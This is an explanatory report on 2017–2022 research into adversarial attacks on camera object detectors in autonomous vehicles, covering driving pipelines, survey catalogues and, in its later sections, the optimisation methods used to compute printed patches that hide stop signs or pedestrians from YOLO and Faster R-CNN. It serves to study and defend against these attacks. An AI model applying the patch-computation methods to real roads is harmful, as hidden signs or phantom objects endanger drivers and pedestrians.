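# Attacks on camera object detection in autonomous vehicles: the studies of 2017 to 2022

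## How a car's camera system detects objects, and what an attack on it is

Autonomous vehicles and driver-assistance systems use cameras to find other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic signs and traffic lights. The images go to an object detector, a neural network that returns boxes, each with an object class (such as "car" or "stop sign") and a confidence score. An attacker can change the input, for instance by putting stickers with a computed pattern on a sign, to make the detector miss an object, report one that is not there, or give a real object the wrong class. Between 2017 and 2022 researchers published dozens of these attacks and tested them on stored images, on printed signs outdoors, in simulators and, in a few cases, on production cars.

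An attack that fools the detector may not change how the car drives, because several other programs process the detector's output before the car brakes or steers.

### From one camera frame to the brakes

Most of this research assumes a modular system, in which separate programs do separate jobs and each passes its results to the next. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such a system to test attacks on stop signs for *SoK*, their survey of security research on autonomous driving. The system is simple enough to follow step by step.

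The first step is detection, which runs 20 times a second. The detector draws boxes around possible objects in the camera frame and gives each box a label and a score. It keeps a box, such as one labelled "stop sign", only if its score reaches a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model.

Object tracking then links detections across frames and continues to follow an object through short gaps in detection. The tracker keeps a record of each object's position and velocity, called a track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where the object should be in the next frame, and the new detection corrects the prediction. A track starts only after the sign has been detected in four frames, and the pipeline deletes it only after 40 consecutive frames (two seconds) without a match. Detectors make many mistakes even without an attack, and these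 two settings filter out most of them.

The detector locates the sign only within the image, but the car has to know how many metres away the sign is in order to brake for it. Shen and colleagues tried two ways of estimating this distance. The first looks up the car's GPS position in a detailed map and uses the distance to the next intersection. The second uses the sign's apparent size in the image, since stop signs come in standard sizes.

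Fusion, an optional step in this pipeline, combines the camera's detections with data from other sources, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar, or a map that already records where stop signs are. With such a map, the car has a second source of information about a stop sign, regardless of what the camera detector returns.

The planner keeps the car in its lane at a desired speed. It also calculates a braking distance from the current speed and a comfortable deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, this distance is about 26 metres. When a tracked stop sign comes within the braking distance, the car slows down. If the track disappears while the car is below its desired speed, the car accelerates again. The control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands 100 times a second.

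At 30 mph the car travels about 27 metres in the two seconds that a track lasts after detections stop. If the detector has picked up the sign early, an attack has to start suppressing detection when the car is roughly 53 metres away for the track to be gone by the time braking should begin. If the attack starts working later, the car will begin braking, although the planner may speed the car up again when the track expires.

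### Driver assistance, driverless operation and end-to-end models

The danger of a missed sign also depends on whether a person is watching the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels of automation. Level 0 offers warnings at most. At Level 1 the system controls either the steering or the speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to monitor the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Shen and colleagues give Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise as examples of Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the system operates under the conditions its makers specified, but must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver under such conditions (robotaxis are the usual example), and Level 5 would need none anywhere.

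If an attack hides a stop sign from the camera system of a Level 2 car, the driver can in principle still see the sign and stop. A driverless car has no driver to correct the error, but Level 4 vehicles commonly combine camera and lidar detections and rely on detailed maps, so an attack that fools only the camera may have less effect. A result on one type of vehicle has to be tested separately on the other before it can be assumed to hold there.

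Some systems replace the separate modules with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry used modular designs almost everywhere because engineers find them easier to debug, interpret and equip with fixed safety rules, and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstrations. This may no longer be true of cars in 2026.

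Recent surveys show that separate detectors remain in use and under study. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists YOLO, a family of detectors, among the most widely used in real-time applications such as autonomous driving. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on separate detectors dated from 2018 to 2026. It also describes attacks on a newer target, general-purpose vision encoders such as the image half of CLIP (a model that matches pictures with text). Several downstream systems can share one encoder, so an attack that corrupts its output affects all of them. These surveys don't establish what share of cars now on the road runs a separate detector, but the results of 2017 to 2022 apply most directly to the cars that do.

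### How a detector gets from an image to a list of boxes

The attacks of this period mostly aimed at two designs. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced the one-stage detector YOLO, which runs a single network once over the whole image. Their version shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, so there are 98 candidates per image, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. A box comes with four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence. In training, the confidence has to match the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how well the box fits. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The cell also predicts how probable each class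 is if an object is present. The score for class *i* is the product:

$$\Pr(\text{Class}_i \mid \text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

A stop sign can therefore drop off the list if either its class probability or its box confidence is too low, and attackers have used both methods.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked the later YOLO v2, which has 80 object classes and a 19 by 19 grid. Each cell has five candidate boxes, for a total of 1,805. The software discards every box whose score is below the threshold. A large sign usually leaves several overlapping boxes, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the one with the best score and removes those that overlap it heavily. The remaining boxes form the list of detections that goes to the tracker.

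*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. The first, a region proposal network, finds places that might contain an object of any kind. It starts with nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position on a coarse grid, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. A typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels gives roughly 20,000 anchors. The network scores each anchor as object or background and adjusts its edges. Non-maximum suppression cuts the set to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time the best 300 or so go to the second stage. That stage assigns a class to each proposal and refines its box.

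Faster R-CNN's two stages made it slower than YOLO. With a large network it processed about 5 frames a second, against 45 for YOLO, though the two were timed on different graphics cards. Faster R-CNN was also more accurate on stop signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that as a stop sign shrank in the image, YOLO stopped detecting it considerably earlier than Faster R-CNN did. A detector may miss a distant sign even without an attack, which matters when interpreting attack results.

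### Adversarial examples, and why detectors resist them

The idea of an adversarial example comes from work on classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, give the usual definition. Take a classifier *C* and an image *x* that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is another image *x′* such that

$$C(x') \neq C(x) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon$$

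where *d* measures how different the two images are and ε is a limit on the difference. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, use much the same definition and describe the changes as imperceptible to people. That description suits edits to an image file but fits road attacks badly, because a pattern generally has to be visible for a camera in a moving car to pick it up. Chen and colleagues allowed visible changes but confined them to the red part of the stop sign, leaving the white lettering alone so that a person could still read it. Eykholt and colleagues aimed for changes that would pass as graffiti or a trick of the light. In practice, studies of road attacks replace the small ε with a looser condition, that the changes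 should not mislead or alarm people. In this wider sense, an adversarial pattern is any texture, light or distortion that someone has computed or chosen to make a model err, and a patch is a pattern confined to a small area.

In 2017 it was unclear whether such patterns could fool detectors. One group had altered stop signs with posters or stickers to fool road-sign classifiers. Lu and colleagues ran standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

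Their explanation was based on cropping. The classifiers had received images cut closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to find its own box and never places it exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly each time. The detector also uses pixels outside the box, where the surroundings can help identify a stop sign.

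Eykholt and colleagues point out that an attacker has to change only one label to fool a classifier, but to hide a sign from YOLO v2, the attacker has to keep the score low in every box of every grid cell that might detect it. As the car approaches, the sign also grows and moves into other cells with different network weights. Attacks on Faster R-CNN face a similar difficulty because, as Chen and colleagues note, many proposals of different sizes cover a single object, and the pattern has to mislead the classification in all of them.

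Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune. Within months, in 2018, Chen's group and Eykholt's group both fooled detectors with printed patterns computed for many distances, angles and positions at once. The arguments of 2017 still explain why the attacks needed this extra work.

### Hiding, appearing and altering

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. The car may then drive through a junction without stopping at the stop sign, or run into the vehicle ahead.

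An appearing attack, which some papers call a creation attack, makes the detector report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that a person would ignore but that YOLO v2 detected as stop signs, though they called these results preliminary. A phantom obstacle or sign can make a car brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. It can also keep the car stopped in the road, blocking other vehicles, for as long as the false detection lasts.

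An altering attack makes the detector give a real object the wrong class. Chen and colleagues, who worked white-box (with full access to the model and its weights), printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN reported as a person or a sports ball. They counted an attack as successful only when the class they had chosen got the highest score. A planner that stops at stop signs would have no reason to stop at one reported as a sports ball. Lu and colleagues had worried about a subtler case, in which the detector reports a stop sign as a yield sign and the car slows down but perhaps does not stop.

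Hiding and altering attacks can overlap. Eykholt and colleagues computed their hiding patterns by lowering the detector's score for "stop sign", a goal that is met whether the detector reports nothing or reports the sign as some other object. Either way, the planner in the pipeline above receives no report of a stop sign.

### Two gaps between a fooled detector and a dangerous car

Shen and colleagues name two gaps that an attack has to cross before it matters on a road. The first is between the pixels a model receives and what an attacker can physically do. An attacker working on a computer can set any pixel to any value, but one at the roadside is limited to physical changes, such as putting a sticker on a sign or shining a light, and cannot control the sky behind the sign. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and they shift some of those they can. Distance, viewing angle, weather and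 the camera change the pattern further before it reaches the network. Even after finding a pixel change that fools the model, an attacker still has the hard problem of designing an object that produces it.

The second gap is between the detector's error and the car's behaviour. An error may not change how the car drives, because the missed object may still be too far away to affect emergency braking, the map may include a stop sign that the detector missed, or tracking may bridge the missed frames. These effects can be seen in a system-level evaluation, which runs the detector with tracking, planning and control, but not in a component-level evaluation, which tests the detector alone.

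In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) estimated how often an attack must fool the detector to defeat tracking as well. With commonly recommended settings and a camera at 30 frames a second, a track starts after 6 frames in which the object is detected and ends after 60 in which it isn't. To erase an object, an attack therefore has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. They concluded that this requires a success rate above 98% per frame, which no attack had then reached. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would succeed in all 60 only about 30% of the time, and one with a 90% rate about 0.2% of the time.

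Real frames are not independent, since a pattern that works at one distance will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later, so long runs are more likely than this suggests. The figure also applies only if a track already exists. An attack that works from the moment the sign comes into view is easier, because it only has to prevent the 6 frames of steady detection needed to start a track.

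Jia and colleagues developed tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits the tracker's tolerance for detection errors. It erases the box around a car and creates a similar box shifted slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track, which gives the track a false sideways velocity. After the detector's output returns to normal, the track keeps drifting for up to two seconds, and the real car goes untracked for about 0.2 seconds until a new track forms. A parked car could appear to cut in, which might trigger an emergency stop, or the car ahead could appear to leave the lane. On 20 clips from a public driving dataset, fooling the detector for three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased boxes succeeded at most 25% of the time. But the clips were recorded, and the method computed patches for individual frames. A printed sticker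 cannot change between frames, so these results do not show that the attack would work with one.

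## What the surveys count

Shen and colleagues, whose stop-sign pipeline is the example above, also compiled the main catalogue of attacks for this period. The *SoK* in its title stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey that sorts a field's papers. The catalogue covers attacks on every AI component of an automated car, and camera object detection is the largest group.

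### Which papers got in

Shen and colleagues went through everything published from 2017 to 2021 at the leading venues in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics, then added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They excluded attacks that change the pixels of a stored image without any argument that someone could cause the same change on a road, such as a 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues that used altered image files against object detectors. They also excluded attacks on kinds of model that typical driving systems don't use, such as general image classifiers.

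This left 53 papers. Of these, 48 present attacks and 8 present defences, including three that present both. The table of attacks has 54 rows for the 48 attack papers because a paper gets a row for each component it attacks. One paper on invisible light, for example, has three rows: object detection, traffic light detection and camera-based localisation (working out where the car is). The survey's percentages for types of attack are shares of these 54 rows, so a paper that attacks several components counts more than once.

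### Physical-world, sensor and cyber-layer attacks

The survey sorts attacks by their vector, meaning the route by which the attacker reaches the AI component.

Physical-world attacks change the car's surroundings. Most alter the texture of an object with patches, posters, vehicle camouflage, or images from a projector or digital billboard. Others change an object's position or its shape, sometimes with a 3D printer. In one lidar attack, a drone held a board at a chosen point in the air so that the detector missed the vehicle in front.

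Sensor attacks feed a sensor false measurements by exploiting how it works. Researchers have attacked cameras by shining lasers or infrared light into the lens, using sound to disturb the image stabiliser, and sticking translucent film with coloured spots on the lens. They have attacked other sensors by injecting false lidar points, radar echoes or GPS signals.

Cyber-layer attacks require access to the system's internals or to the environment where engineers develop it. An attacker might install malware or tamper with training so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears.

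Physical-world attacks make up 63.0% of the rows, sensor attacks 27.8% and cyber-layer attacks 11.1%. The total exceeds 100% because one row counts in two classes. Changes to texture alone account for about half of all attacks. Shen and colleagues think this is because printing a texture is the most direct way to bring the pixel changes of earlier digital attacks into the physical world.

The share of cyber-layer attacks is unusually small. In earlier surveys of drones and of speech recognition, more than half of the attacks were cyber-layer attacks. Many of them went through a communication channel specific to the technology, such as a drone's radio link to its ground station, and no paper in the driving catalogue had studied a comparable channel. Shen and colleagues suggest studying the wireless updates to a driverless car's maps and the link through which a remote operator takes over a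 stranded car.

### The 22 rows on camera object detection

The table below gives the camera detection rows, with the years Shen and colleagues assign to them. A gray-box attacker has some information, such as the model's confidence scores or the camera's parameters, but not access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker has no access to the vehicle's internals.

| Year | First author | Vector | What the attacker uses | Knowledge |
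|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Lu | Physical-world | Posters of stop signs | White-box |
| 2018 | Eykholt | Physical-world | Patches and posters on stop signs | White-box |
| 2018 | Chen | Physical-world | Posters of stop signs | White-box |
| 2019 | Zhao | Physical-world | Patches on stop signs | White-box |
| 2019 | Xiao | Physical-world | Vehicle shape | White-box |
| 2019 | Zhang | Physical-world | Vehicle camouflage | Gray-box |
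| 2020 | Nassi | Physical-world | Images on digital billboards | White- or black-box |
| 2020 | Man | Sensor | Light that causes lens flare | White-box |
| 2020 | Hong | Cyber-layer | Compromised software module | White-box |
| 2020 | Huang | Physical-world | Vehicle camouflage | White-box |
| 2020 | Wu | Physical-world | Printed clothing | White-box |
| 2020 | Xu | Physical-world | Printed clothing | White-box |
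| 2020 | Hu | Physical-world | Vehicle camouflage | Gray-box |
| 2020 | Hamdi | Physical-world | Type unspecified | Gray-box |
| 2021 | Ji | Sensor | Sound aimed at the image stabiliser | Gray-box |
| 2021 | Lovisotto | Physical-world | Projected pattern | Black-box |
| 2021 | Wang (*I Can See the Light*) | Sensor | Invisible light | Gray-box |
| 2021 | Köhler | Sensor | Light that exploits the line-by-line shutter | Black-box |
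| 2021 | Wang (*Daedalus*) | Physical-world | Type unspecified | Black-box |
| 2021 | Zolfi | Sensor | Translucent film on the lens | White-box |
| 2021 | Wang (*Dual Attention Suppression*) | Physical-world | Vehicle camouflage | Gray-box |
| 2021 | Zhu | Sensor | Small bulbs, against thermal cameras | White-box |

Some of these labels are inferences. The survey's text doesn't give a vector for Hamdi's attack or for *Daedalus*, but the published totals for the whole table add up only if both are physical-world attacks. The white-box labels are inferred by elimination, because the text identifies all the gray-box attacks and four of the five black-box ones. The fifth may be Nassi's, since showing an image on a billboard doesn't require knowledge of the detector, or it may concern another component.

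Shen and colleagues do not report what share of the attacks on camera detection used each attack vector. By this report's count of their rows, 15 of the 22 attacks are physical-world (68%), 6 are sensor attacks (27%) and 1 is a cyber-layer attack (5%), close to the proportions for driving systems as a whole. About 13 of the 22 are white-box.

Sixteen of the 22 date from 2020 or 2021, so most of this research was recent when the survey appeared. Work on sensor attacks came from a narrower group of researchers. Security venues published four of the six, while the physical-world attacks came mostly from computer vision and machine learning. Shen and colleagues describe stop-sign attacks as the most studied type in the field, but in their text they name stop signs as the altered object in only four of these rows. Five rows involve the surface or shape of a vehicle.

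### Rows that fit the rules badly

*GhostImage: Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Image Classification Systems*, by Man and colleagues, has a row under object detection, although Shen and colleagues give general image classification as their example of a target outside their scope.

The two clothing papers, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu and colleagues) and *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu and colleagues), aim to hide a person from detectors in general. Neither title mentions vehicles, but the results may matter for driving because cars have to detect pedestrians. Zhu and colleagues' paper is also about pedestrians, but it deals with thermal infrared cameras, and its results may not carry over to visible-light cameras. The survey classes it as a sensor attack on the grounds that the attacker projects light at the camera, although the small bulbs used could as easily be classed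 as a physical object in the scene.

The catalogue counts its earliest paper, from 2017, as an attack, although the paper reports a negative result. It is a companion to the study by Lu and colleagues discussed above, and its title begins *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples*.

In the cyber-layer row, the study by Hong and colleagues describes an attacker who compromises a module in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework that some driving systems have used to pass messages between components, and then alters those messages. The detector may have made no mistake. The previous section defined an attack on detection as one that changes the detector's input, so this attack hardly qualifies.

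The proportions don't depend much on these choices. Without *GhostImage*, the clothing papers and the thermal camera paper, 13 of the remaining 18 rows (72%) are physical-world attacks and 4 (22%) are sensor attacks. Removing Lu's row as well makes the physical-world share 12 of 17 (71%). The catalogue is reliable enough to show that researchers mostly altered objects in front of the camera, but a difference of one or two rows between categories means little.

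### Papers from 2022, and the older surveys

The systematic search stopped at 2021, so the table of attacks has only one entry from 2022, on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image). It omits several studies of physical-world camera attacks from that year. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wei Jia and colleagues attacked traffic-sign recognition with physical signs. In *Rolling Colors*, Chen Yan and colleagues used lasers against cameras that read traffic lights. *FCA* by Donghua Wang and colleagues and *DTA* by Suryanto and colleagues present new camouflage patterns for vehicles.

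Earlier surveys cover still less of the period. Shen and colleagues compare their catalogue with four of them. *Cybersecurity for autonomous vehicles* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) and *The Security of Autonomous Driving* (2019) cover sensors, hardware and in-car networks, but contain little on the AI components. Qayyum and colleagues (2020) and Deng and colleagues (2021) discuss AI, but most of the attacks they include are generic ones whose effect on a driving system nobody had studied.

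Those last two surveys also concentrate on work from 2019 and earlier. Only 8 of the 53 papers in the newer catalogue are from that period, so the earlier surveys could have covered few of the other 45. Anyone who relied on them would have missed almost all the sensor attacks on cameras, for example, because the first in the table dates from 2020.

### The 2026 survey and the move to several sensors

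Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, cover attacks on perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data. They searched academic databases with terms such as "camera spoofing", "LiDAR spoofing" and "multi-sensor fusion", and followed citations in both directions. They found 124 candidates and kept 48 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2025.

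The next table compares the two catalogues. The counts are this report's own, based on the rows of each catalogue, and "fusion" includes attacks on localisation that combines several sensors.

| Target | Shen and colleagues, 54 rows | Khan and colleagues, 48 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Camera perception | 32 (59%) | 17 (35%) |
| Lidar perception | 11 (20%) | 17 (35%) |
| Radar | 1 (2%) | 7 (15%) |
| Fusion | 3 (6%) | 7 (15%) |
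| Other | 7 (13%) | 0 |

The smaller share of camera attacks in the newer catalogue could come from the selection of papers, rather than from researchers moving to lidar and radar. The newer catalogue goes back to 2019, so it could have included 19 of the 22 camera detection attacks in the older one. Judging by authors and descriptions, only about four of those 19 reappear. The attacks by Nassi, Lovisotto, Köhler and Zolfi are all absent. Khan and colleagues set out to show how attacks developed from single sensors to fusion, which is a reasonable purpose, but we can't tell from their sample whether the share of camera research fell.

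Only some of their camera studies are about object detection. By their classification, five concern the detection, tracking or classification of objects, and four concern traffic-sign recognition. The others deal with lane markings, distance estimates from a single image, localisation, or processing time.

Security researchers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make an output wrong, from attacks on availability, which delay or stop it. In the older catalogue, Shen and colleagues found that 96.3% of attacks targeted integrity and none targeted availability. The newer catalogue includes an availability attack by Ma and colleagues that creates large numbers of false boxes to slow down object tracking. A car that receives a correct detection too late may still fail to brake in time, so a test that measures only the accuracy of the boxes could miss this danger.

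The 2026 survey's main addition is its treatment of fusion. Khan and colleagues distinguish two designs. In early fusion, the system combines data from the sensors before it looks for objects, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches their results. The system projects a lidar box into the image and treats it as the same object as a camera box if their intersection over union is above a set threshold. An attacker who fools both detectors in the same place can therefore produce a false match.

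The 2026 catalogue contains some evidence against relying on a second sensor to protect a driverless car from camera attacks. For example, Zhu and colleagues built objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together, and Cheng and colleagues attacked a fusion system through the camera alone.

The evidence is thin, and some of it is old. Three of the seven fusion studies were already in the 2022 catalogue, including one from 2021 on objects that neither camera nor lidar detects. Khan and colleagues add their own demonstration, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar points to create a phantom object. They only simulated it digitally, so it supports the claim that fusion logic can fail but doesn't show that anyone could carry out the attack on a road.

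### What a count of papers can show

Among the 50 rows on modular driving systems in their catalogue, Shen and colleagues found no attack aimed at prediction (forecasting how other road users will move) or at planning. They attribute this to the dominance of physical attacks, which reach the sensors and perception first and can influence later modules only through them. The lack of papers therefore does not show that those modules are secure.

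The percentages are much less useful for judging risk. Each row counts once, whether the attack worked on a moving car or only in a simulator, and whether it required a printed sheet or specialist equipment. An attack can also be popular with researchers for reasons unrelated to what a criminal would choose. Patches, for example, are convenient to study because they are cheap to print and easy to compare with earlier patches. Researchers probably seldom publish failed attacks, so the number of successes is little help in estimating how often a new attempt would succeed.

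Many of the counted results are also hard for other groups to check. Shen and colleagues found public code for only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences and 1 of 12 sensor attacks, compared with more than half of the papers in computer vision and machine learning. Sensor attacks usually involve custom hardware, which is harder to share than software, and this partly explains the difference. But one of the best-known stop-sign attacks, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019, also had no public code, and Shen and colleagues could not match its published success rates when they tried to rebuild it.

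## How an attack pattern is computed

Most of the physical-world attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued use a computed pattern. The attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, measures how close it comes to fooling the detector, changes it slightly to bring it closer, and repeats. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, except that an attacker changes the image and leaves the network fixed.

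### A gradient step on one image

Both procedures need a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from some goal. For an ordinary classifier, the loss *J*(*x*, *y*) is small when the network confidently gives image *x* its true label *y*, and large when it prefers another label. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, which shows how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, give the formula for the fast gradient sign method, which uses this information in a single step:

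$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, adding it where an increase would raise the loss and subtracting it where an increase would lower the loss. Each change may be too small to see, but a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 values, and all the changes push the loss up.

A single step is fast but often isn't enough, because the gradient is accurate only close to the original image. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired wrong label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

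These calculations require white-box access. An attacker without the weights can run them on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers.

### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed on one image may fail on the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that such patterns often stop working after a minor change of angle or lighting. Their solution, expectation over transformation, optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. The attacker chooses a range of rotations, sizes, positions, brightness levels and amounts of camera noise. Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the program samples views at random from these ranges at each step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step, at least 8 of them new.

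The method was tested on an image classifier. For 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier chose the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average. It also labelled a 3D-printed turtle with a computed texture as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A classifier doesn't have to find the object first, so these figures don't measure how well the method works on detectors.

A pattern that has to work across a wider range of views generally has to change the object more. Patterns for road signs are so visible partly because a car's camera captures a sign from many distances, and the pattern has to work at most of those distances.

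Researchers disagreed about where the views should come from. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) argued that simulation misses some physical effects. They introduced the algorithm RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), which combines simulated changes with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles and in different light. When Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 to detectors in 2018, they simulated the sign's rotation and position, because lining the pattern up with signs in photographs taken from different angles would have complicated the program. The printed turtle suggests that simulated views can be enough, although it was a small object, not a full-sized road sign.

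### The general objective

Combining the average with two penalties gives the objective behind many of the printed patterns. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[L\big(F(x + t(M \cdot \delta))\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \text{TV}(M \cdot \delta) + \mu\, \text{NPS}(M \cdot \delta)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the pattern, a grid of pixel values that the program can change.
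- *M* is the mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may print something and zeros elsewhere.
- *x* is a scene containing the object, drawn from a collection *X*.
- *t* is a transformation drawn from the range *T*. It turns, resizes and positions the pattern to match the object in the scene.
- *F* is the detector, and *F*(…) is its full set of candidate boxes and scores.
- *L* is the attack loss, which falls as the detector's output gets closer to what the attacker wants.
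- 𝔼 is the average over scenes and transformations.
- TV is total variation, a measure of roughness.
- NPS is the non-printability score, which measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce.
- λ and μ are weights that the attacker chooses, usually by trial and error.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used an objective of this kind to compute a patch that hides people from YOLO v2. They started from random pixel values and ran the detector on photographs of people to find where to place the patch. They then rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, randomly changed its size, brightness and contrast, and pasted it onto each person. The program worked backwards through the detector and these changes to calculate how each pixel in the patch affected the loss. It then adjusted the pixels and repeated the process with another batch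 of photographs. The program has a gradient to follow only if every operation between the patch and the loss is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a pixel produces a small, calculable change in the result.

If the attacker doesn't average over views, the pattern works only in the positions the optimisation covered. In their first experiments on detectors, Eykholt and colleagues found that a pattern failed once the sign moved to another part of the image. Chen and colleagues averaged over views in *ShapeShifter*, but they didn't simulate the distortion of a sign seen from the side. When they photographed their three strongest printed signs indoors from 5 feet away at a 60-degree angle, Faster R-CNN still detected all three as stop signs, with confidence between 70% and 93%.

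Without the mask, the program would also change the background, which the attacker doesn't control. The mask's position affects how well the attack works, so for their classifier attacks Eykholt's group computed the pattern twice. The first run allowed changes anywhere on the sign but penalised changing many pixels, and the pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. The second run confined the pattern to those areas. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes simple black or white stickers that go in the same place on every traffic sign, which is meant to avoid computing a pattern for each one.

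Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j}| + |\delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j}|$$

Total variation is zero for a plain red area and very high for a fine black-and-white checkerboard. The original RP2 limited the overall size of the changes instead. On detectors, this produced very pixelated patterns that worked less well, especially from further away. Switching to total variation gave smoother patterns that worked at longer range, probably because a distant sign covers few pixels in the camera image, so fine detail blurs together while broad patches of colour remain visible.

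The non-printability score compares each colour *p* in the pattern with a list *C* of colours that the printer can reproduce:

$$\text{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{p \in \delta} \prod_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Thys and colleagues replaced the product with the distance to the nearest printable colour. In both versions, a printable colour adds nothing to the score. Without this term, the program may choose colours that the printer can't reproduce, so the printed pattern would differ from the optimised one.

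The evidence that the printability term is necessary is weaker than the evidence for averaging over views. Chen and colleagues did not include the term in their objective, and their best printed signs still fooled Faster R-CNN in most indoor positions. Athalye and colleagues dealt with the same problem by including random colour errors among the simulated transformations. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) nevertheless describes both penalties as usual for patches meant for the real world, and notes that the resulting patches are still conspicuous.

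### Hiding a sign from YOLO

The attack loss *L* depends on the attacker's goal and on the detector. To hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues used the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the output:

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

Here *s* indexes the grid cells, *b* indexes the boxes in each cell, and *P* is the probability that the detector assigns to "stop sign" in a given box. The program lowers the maximum of *P* over all cells and boxes until it falls below the detection threshold, so the detector no longer reports a stop sign in any box.

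An invented example shows why the loss has to cover all the boxes. Suppose three candidate boxes, A, B and C, overlap heavily on the same stop sign, and the confidence threshold is 0.4. Without an attack, all three pass the threshold. Non-maximum suppression then keeps A, which has the highest score, and deletes B and C as duplicates.

| What the attacker lowers | A | B | C | What the detector reports |
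|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Stop sign, from box A |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Stop sign, from box B |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Stop sign, from box C |
| A, B and C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Nothing |

If the attacker lowers only A's score, the detector no longer deletes B, which takes A's place. The detection then has a lower score and its box may be slightly less accurate, but the car still detects the stop sign. Because the loss uses the maximum score, the program lowers A until B has the highest score, then lowers B, and so on. An average would be a poor measure, since scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 average only 0.22 but still leave C above the threshold.

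Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, identified this replacement of one box by another as a common reason for failed attacks. They changed the objective to reward false detections as well as the loss of true ones, because they expected false boxes to get in the way of replacements. Their method lowered mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors, averaged over object classes) by an average of 12 points more than the best earlier method of its kind. But they could change any pixel in the image files they attacked, so it isn't clear that a printed patch could do the same.

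An attacker also has to decide whether to lower the class probability or the box confidence, which Thys and colleagues call the objectness score. They compared three versions of their patch on a test set of pedestrian photographs, with a threshold of 0.4, and tested a patch of random noise as a control. The table gives the share of people detected in the unaltered photographs that YOLO v2 still detected after a patch was added.

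| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the class probability | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower the objectness score | 26.5% |

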